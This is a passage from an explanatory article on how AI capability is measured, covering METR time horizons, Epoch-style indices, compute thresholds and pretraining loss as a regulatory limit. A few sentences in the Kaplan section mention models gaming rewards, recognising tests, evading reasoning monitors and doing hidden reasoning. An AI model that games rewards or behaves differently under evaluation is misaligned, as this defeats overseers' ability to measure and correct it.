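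Some of the data fit this explanation. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration. The acceleration also looks smaller in the mathematics index than in the ECI. Only one benchmark in that index dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30 to 40% lower than those of the others.

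But Lewis admits that this explanation is far from proven. Steeper benchmarks don't create a false acceleration by themselves, because the formula accounts for slope. The old benchmarks may seem shallow only because most of the models tested on them were recent ones that scored near the top. Recalculating the index using only the earlier or only the later benchmarks would help test the explanation, but Lewis didn't do this, expecting that so little data would be too noisy to show any change of pace, real or not.

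A change in the tests of 2024 also can't explain why Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in October 2025. That result would disappear only if an AECI point at the top of the scale represented about half as much capability as a point lower down. That would be a large distortion, but the benchmark scores alone can't rule it out.

### What the order alone can support

Even if we don't trust the intervals, the index shows that the best models of late 2025 were more capable on these tests than those of 2023. The order of models with close scores is less certain, because their plausible ranges can overlap. In a table from Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, with a range of 148.9 to 157.0.

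The order of the scores can also show how far one group of models is behind another in time. In the same table, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145.1, just above the 144.9 of OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April. This puts the Chinese model nearly seven months behind, though error in the scores makes the gap uncertain. The estimate depends on the order of the scores and the release dates, so stretching the scale would not change it.

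A ranking also allows some comparisons of size. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-5 is bigger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 because it includes that step. But the ranking doesn't show whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was bigger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Counting places in the ranking wouldn't help, because a company that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one would appear to have made a hundred times as much progress.

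The order of the models is enough to compare two developers' speeds if both cover the same part of the scale. If one company took twelve months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took six, the second was twice as fast over that range, however large the range is. But METR compares Anthropic's progress over two different parts of the scale, a lower one before October 2025 and a higher one afterwards. The order alone shows that the models kept improving, but not that they improved twice as fast.

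## Measuring ability by the length of tasks

A ten-point rise on the ECI is hard to explain to anyone who doesn't know the index. METR measures progress in a more familiar unit, the hour. A system's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A system with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take that person two hours. The system's own working time plays no part in the figure, though people often assume it shows how long a system can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

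### From a stopwatch to a horizon

The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives some examples. A question about the syntax of a programming language takes a person a few seconds, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours, and fixing the control program of a four-wheeled robot takes about 30 hours.

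METR calculates a horizon in four steps:

1. Several skilled programmers, typically about four, attempt each task while METR times them. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two.
2. The AI system attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
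4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable human completion times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite, for example because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR used an expert's estimate.

The curve in the third step is

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

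where *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the system's horizon, β is the slope and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. But Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR gets a task's difficulty from a stopwatch.

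The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first figures for that model, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve. From 27 to 289 minutes is about 3.4 doublings, over which the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the odds shrink by a third each time task length doubles (β is about 0.41).

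### If failure were equally likely in every minute

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simpler model, in which a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance with a half-life of *h*:

chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

One would expect this if a long task were a chain of small steps and one failed step ruined the whole task. The chance of getting all *k* steps right would then be *p*^*k*, as it was for repeated attempts.

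For Opus 4.5, the half-life model puts the 80% horizon at 289 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27. The two curves agree at 50% by design and differ everywhere else:

| Human time of the task | METR's type of curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 99.5% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

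On METR's curve, Opus 4.5 fails short tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would imply, and completes long ones more often. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. If a tenth of all short tasks contain something a model can't do, its success rate will stay below 90% however short they get. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time. That figure would have been about 60% if success had depended only on the model and the task's length.

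Agents may also notice and fix some of their mistakes, which would make long tasks less risky than the half-life model assumes. Or the gap may come partly from how the curve is fitted. The suite combines tasks that take a few seconds with much longer ones, and a single curve has to fit both. Lewis notes that if someone edits the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its horizon oddly falls by about 25%. The extra successes make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

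GPT-5's first 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. That could mean Opus 4.5 got better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones. The difference could also be mostly noise, because the suite had so few long tasks at the time.

### Running out of hard tasks

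Lee lists horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and, on a later estimate, about three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR originally found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. For models released since 2023, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days, or a little over four months.

In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66. An ordinary benchmark runs into a ceiling when models get too good for it, but on METR's test the error bars grow instead. To find where a system's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest it had. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours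 to 8 or 20. (METR later lowered that estimate to 12 after correcting a mistake in its calculations.)

People drew strong conclusions from the result anyway. One forecaster's median guess for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the forecaster took February's 12-hour result as a sign that this guess was too low. It may well have been, but METR's interval for that result ran from roughly the horizon of Opus 4.5 to nearly three times the forecast.

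METR had already tried to address the problem in January by increasing the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of them. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger suite "now nearly saturated". Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

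Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can take a month off from their jobs to attempt such a task, and some of those who try will fail.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and others that are more open-ended. It found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

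Using estimated times extends the chart but makes the new part less certain. If METR estimates that a task would take people 100 hours and it would really take 50, a model that solves such tasks half the time gets a horizon twice as long as it should. If METR overestimates every task by the same factor, all horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unchanged. If it overestimates only the longest tasks, the newest models' horizons are too long and progress looks faster than it is.

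*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis published nine days after the update, tested how much such errors could matter. It allowed for the small number of human attempts, the failed attempts that METR leaves out and the tasks that no tester completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would multiply or divide them by 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, a bias that might change the trend.

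Nguyen and Fithian raise another problem with adding longer tasks. On the tasks METR had before November, difficulty for AI systems rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed, apart from one flat stretch. This pattern may not continue for tasks of 100 hours. If those tasks are hardly any harder for AI than tasks of 30 hours, a small improvement in AI could lengthen horizons sharply.

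### Tidy tasks and a small group of testers

Real work is messier than METR's tasks. A program can grade METR's tasks, they involve no other people, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues listed these differences themselves in 2025 and scored the tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, no model at the time had a success rate above 30%, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should be treated as the main result.

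METR replies that a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean an AI system can do eight hours of an employee's work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, although it found similar exponential trends in other fields. METR thus concedes most of Witkin's point about how much models can do and defends only the trend. Figures from inside companies also suggest that METR needs to concede this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours at the company in October 2026.

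Witkin's harshest criticism concerns the people METR timed. For 97 of the tasks in the original study, METR had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, and it recruited the testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, but the fastest person to complete a task also got a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on it. On a four-hour task the bonus was four hours' pay, so the extra hourly pay from working slowly would usually not have been worth the risk of losing it. The small sample is a better objection, and ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives some idea of how much it matters.

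Familiarity with the work may matter even more than the choice of testers. METR's testers started each task without prior context, like a new employee or a freelancer. Lewis mentions that when METR gave testers tasks from the maintenance of its own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as the testers. A task could therefore count as ten hours or one, depending on who does it. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of ten corresponds to about 13 months of progress, so this gap matters a lot when estimating what a model can take over today but only modestly when forecasting for 2030.

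Contamination is harder to assess. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks in the largest part of the original suite and found that 11 had public solutions. Models may have memorised some of those solutions. If so, their measured horizons are too long, though nobody knows by how much.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the whole idea in *The latest AI scaling graph*, because how long a task takes people depends on many things besides how hard it is. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer if the passage is longer. Marcus and Davis thought one could probably assemble two sets of questions that GPT-4 would get half right, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes. GPT-4's horizon of four minutes would then be an accident of METR's choice of tasks. They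 also asked where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years.

METR avoids the crudest version of this problem by counting only work that can't easily be split up. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Counting the words in a very long text doesn't qualify as a long task either, because many people could each count a page.

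The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI better in some fields than in others. Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts difficulty well overall on METR's software tasks. But METR found only a weak relationship in tests of video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Marcus and Davis were therefore too pessimistic about the software tasks, but right to object when people applied the chart to everything else.

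### Is 50% too low a bar?

In May 2026 many people took the Mythos result to mean that METR's tests could no longer measure the best models. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed out that this was true only at 50% success, and that the same tasks left plenty of room at 80% or 95%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos, compared with 16 at 50%. (A constant risk of failure would put it at just over five hours, so the half-life model fits these figures much better than it fitted those for Opus 4.5.)

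METR also publishes the 80% figures and says their trend is very similar. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly shows that the curve is unreliable at that level.

METR has good statistical reasons to use a 50% success rate, but they don't much help a company that wants to leave a system unsupervised. The company would need to test the system many times on its own kind of task.

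### Hours are a ratio scale, but ability may not be

Time has a true zero, so a 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people three times as long as those at a four-hour horizon. But the system with the longer horizon isn't necessarily three times as capable. Similarly, when the column of mercury in a thermometer doubles in length, that doesn't mean the water is twice as hot.

METR's later estimates were 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute increase would be larger than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. He concedes that the example is somewhat unfair, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain, but other pairs of models give similar results.

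Lewis's explanation is that human time itself rises exponentially with difficulty, roughly as

human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − the person's ability)

An adult can recall the answer to 7 × 8 at once but might need weeks with textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral examination in mathematics. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need by ten, a model that gains one step a year will have a horizon that grows tenfold a year. The model's ability would be rising steadily, and the exponential curve would come from how people slow down on hard problems. METR's raw results can also be read this way. Each additional 6% of the tasks that a model solves goes with about one doubling of its horizon, so a chart of the share of tasks solved looks much like METR's chart on a logarithmic scale.

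The formula doesn't prove that ability is the logarithm of time. Lewis accepts that the numbers are consistent with treating either time or its logarithm as ability, and that the choice is one of interpretation. Hours may well be the natural unit for employers, because they pay for hours. There is good evidence that the horizon is growing exponentially for METR's kind of task, but the claim that AI ability is growing exponentially adds an assumption that METR's data can't test.

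Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in task length don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better on all 12 of their measures. The curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks at both ends of that range were about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

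Their model also gives each AI system an ability score that doesn't depend on human time in the same way. More encouragingly for METR, these scores were almost identical to its horizons on the logarithmic chart after rescaling. METR may therefore have quite accurately charted a general ability to solve its tasks, even where the times in minutes or hours were wrong.

### Replacing hours with money

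In the summer of 2026 METR proposed a measure that uses money instead of time. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI system and human experts would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the idea came from earlier tests, where agents often beat people on cheap, simple tasks but fell behind as budgets grew. The measure adds up the costs of running the AI, computing for experiments and the experts' time, and it gives credit for partial progress instead of scoring only pass or fail.

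METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Starting in May 2024, volunteers cut the training time in 82 steps from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model, METR concluded that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

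Suppose an AI system finds a 1% speed-up for $1,000 and then gets stuck. If people would need $2,500 to match it, its expenditure horizon is $2,500, even though the last $1,500 of its budget produced no further speed-up. METR gave several models up to $10,000 per run. Each run started from a version that people had already optimised heavily. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 for all the human work on the contest.

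A result of a few thousand dollars and a horizon of 16 hours are closer than they look, because 16 hours of work at $150 an hour costs $2,400. However, the two results come from different models and very different kinds of task. In the speedrun, contributors had already found the easy improvements and had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

A dollar figure has its own weaknesses as a measure of ability. A model's expenditure horizon can rise without any change in the model if the price of running it halves or engineers' wages go up. The estimate of human costs is also very uncertain, and METR tested none of the models released that summer, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. But an employer choosing between a person and a machine for a job has to compare prices anyway, and that choice doesn't depend on whether each extra dollar on the scale represents an equal gain in ability.

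## Training compute and prediction loss as substitutes for tests

METR ran short of hard tasks, and a measure in dollars changes whenever chip prices do. Lawmakers need a steadier measure, preferably one that a company can calculate before it trains a model. Laboratories need one too, because they have to commit a very large computing budget before they have a model to test. Both groups have turned to measures that don't involve tasks. Lawmakers mostly look at how much computation goes into training a model, while laboratories track how well the model predicts text.

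### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act gives makers of models with "systemic risk" extra duties, such as assessing serious dangers and reporting incidents. A model usually falls into that group because it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

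This definition only ranks models and doesn't specify anything a model must be able to do. On a literal reading, a model could lose its high-impact capabilities without changing, because better models came out. The Act also doesn't specify which tests determine the ranking, and the order of two close models can depend on the harness used to test them.

To make the rule usable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). A common estimate of the total is

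training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A model with 100 billion parameters would pass the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. That would take 29 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. The total includes the compute used for fine-tuning, but not the compute a model later uses to answer questions. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on advanced AI largely assume that models become more capable through bigger training runs, just as companies were turning to having models reason for longer when they are used.

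A bigger problem is that training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 3 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the threshold.

The rate at which training becomes more efficient is very uncertain. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. But their largest runs used only a millionth of the EU's compute threshold, and the leading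 companies keep their best methods secret, so the rate for those companies could well be higher.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some had used far fewer, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These models could still exceed the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. But California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers only models above 10²⁶, so most of the year's Claude models, including some that were the best available, would fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Outsiders have to estimate these figures unless a company discloses them, so they can't easily tell whether a model is above a threshold, even though computing is supposed to be easy to count.

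### Loss and perplexity

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. To see how well it predicts, researchers give it text that they kept out of its training and look at the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

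Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The values of −ln *p* are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. UNIFORM, the imaginary program that picks from 50,000 tokens at random, has a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,000.

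A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. A program can store a text using −log₂ *p* bits for each token, which comes to 1, 2 and 3 bits in the example, so better predictions make smaller files. Loss can therefore be measured in bits, a proper unit with a true zero, and nobody has to write questions or mark answers. For these reasons, loss looks much more like a physical quantity than a benchmark score does.

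### Scaling laws

It even obeys something like a physical law. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as researchers increase a model's size, its training data and the computing they spend on it, over a range of many orders of magnitude. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*P*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

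where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is the floor, the part of the text that no model could predict. The other two shrink as the model and the data grow, and ten times as much data cuts the last term roughly in half.

DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicted that a smaller model trained on more data would reach a lower loss with about the same compute. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla also did better on most tests. So training compute alone doesn't determine a model's loss or its abilities.

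OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But unlike Carnot's formula, a scaling law has constants that depend on the training text, how it is split into tokens and the training method. A scaling law also isn't an upper limit on performance, because it describes one training recipe and researchers beat it whenever they find a better one.

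### Emergent abilities

Most importantly, a scaling law doesn't predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters.

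Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. With partial credit for each correct token, the score rises steadily too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

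That explained many of the jumps but not all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes did about equally well on the same tasks when they had the same loss. On some tests, including GSM8K, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below about 2.2, even with smoother scoring. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reported that results on particular tasks followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. Partial credit is also of limited use to someone who needs the whole answer, since a sum with four of its five digits correct is still wrong.

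### Pachocki's proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models and proposed using loss to decide how fast AI development should go. The test text is a sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* links several levels of loss to abilities that appeared at about the same point (the perplexities here follow from the formula above):

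| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A model OpenAI tried on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that loss has stayed informative since GPT-2, while benchmarks have come and gone. Loss also reflects efficiency gains, which a compute threshold misses. He thinks the most surprising abilities arise in pretraining and later training mostly brings them out. On this view, a limit on loss would slow the arrival of abilities nobody has yet thought to test for.

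The table is weakest in its last row, where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" but doesn't know what they will be. He concedes that nobody could have been sure of the earlier ones in advance either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI whom thezvi quoted, made the same point more bluntly. A regulator who sees a loss of 0.70 can conclude only that the model predicts code better than the last one did, not what new capabilities it has.

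Equal drops in loss may not mean equal gains in ability either. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest loss achievable on OpenAI's text, and expects small drops near that floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but about a quarter if it were 0.30.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but objected to using loss alone as a limit. After pretraining, companies use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. This can make a model much more capable. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the gain because it measures the base model, before reinforcement learning begins.

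IT之家 reported the figures in Kaplan's article, which set loss beside the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's models differed even more:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. This argument depends only on which model ranks higher, so it holds even if AECI points are not equal in size.

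Loss is still useful despite the results in the table. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had little or none of the kind of training that produced o1 and o3. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) judged that GPT-4.5 probably hadn't had very effective reinforcement learning. Of the two models, the one with the lower loss has the higher score. This suggests that ability depends on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that loss measures only the effect of pretraining.

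Whether a limit on loss also limits the finished model depends on how much the second stage of training can add to a given base model. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's public scale. Nobody has shown that o3 was near the limit of what the second stage can add. thezvi noted that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so someone tracking only loss would have missed nearly all the progress made in that time. Reasoning models arrived in those years, and Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up at about the time companies began to use more reinforcement learning.

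### Has pretraining sped up?

The loss then began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, the decline should instead slow if computing grows by the same factor every year, because the avoidable loss then shrinks by the same fraction each year and each drop is smaller than the last.

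One obvious worry is that AI has started to speed up its own development. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that METR had left out a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

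Catching up probably explains much of the bend. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76, which existed by November 2026. That is about twice the slow rate, rather than seven times. A company that has caught up might return to the old pace or continue at the new one.

Part of the pattern might also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reported a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a passage into 25 tokens and another's splits it into 20. If each model needs 35 bits to store the passage, they predict it equally well, but the first has a loss of 1.4 bits per token and the second 1.75. Leaving such a change uncorrected would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the bend look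 sharper. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the graph's shape might be an artefact. thezvi doubted that it was, but noted that the sample of test text was small.

### Comparing companies, and gaming the number

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves the tokenizer problem, since both models in the example need 0.35 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this for comparisons between companies. Microsoft could already compare its models with OpenAI's, because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test text. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

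The choice of text is harder to standardise. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well whatever its other abilities, and OpenAI accepts that this makes its test a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Patel and Han used benchmarks instead of comparing losses because their models had been trained on different data. A common test set would also have to be kept secret from the companies whose models it was meant to compare.

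Kaplan also objects on the basis of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops working well once people have a reason to manipulate it. Companies want to look good on benchmarks, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their base models look bad. A company could, for instance, leave code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage. The official loss would then stay above the limit, while the finished model could program just as well.

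Even an honest company would have reason to work harder on reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, Kaplan warned that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Models with larger pretraining runs have recently done better on Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan cautioned, though, that they may also be better at recognising tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. They might then make a larger jump once the limit was lifted.

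Pachocki's and Kaplan's proposals are more alike than the argument about loss suggests. Pachocki wants common limits based on loss "and other measurements". Companies would promise not to cross them until they could monitor AI well enough. One milestone might be a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, such as the ECI, with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Kaplan's proposal also includes tracking how much AI speeds up research, placing outside auditors inside the companies, and having companies wait a while before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor.

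Loss should be on Kaplan's list of measurements, since it can show that a base model is stronger before anyone has trained it to do anything useful. Finding out what the finished model can do would still require tests, which bring back the problems with harnesses, saturation and models that recognise a test. Monitoring may also get harder because, as Kaplan concedes, a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

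## From test results to work in the world

A company that buys an AI system mostly wants to know what will happen when its staff use it. Lewis describes two steps toward an answer, first from a measurement to the ability it measures, then from that ability to whatever people care about. The second step can fail even when the first is perfect. For example, a stopwatch measures running speed very well, and speed helps in football, but sprint times alone are a poor basis for picking a team.

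### How a job differs from a test

When a fault in a shop's payment software is used as a benchmark task, it comes with a written description, and the work ends when the hidden tests pass. A programmer at the shop might start with a customer's complaint that turns out to describe two different faults. The programmer has to ask a colleague why the code works as it does, learn that another team is about to replace part of it, and decide whether a quick repair will do. A mistake could charge thousands of customers twice. A poor design might cause no trouble until someone tries to add a new currency a year later.

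A programmer's colleagues also expect more than code that passes the tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described code by AI agents that often passed every test case but very rarely passed a manual review. Real work usually has a budget too, but as Witkin points out, few of METR's original tasks required an agent to economise on anything.

Checking results can be slow even in mathematics, where there is a right answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts with results from an internal model. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). It may take years to find out whether a company chose the right research direction.

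The kind of work matters as much as its messiness. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen.

### The cost of checking

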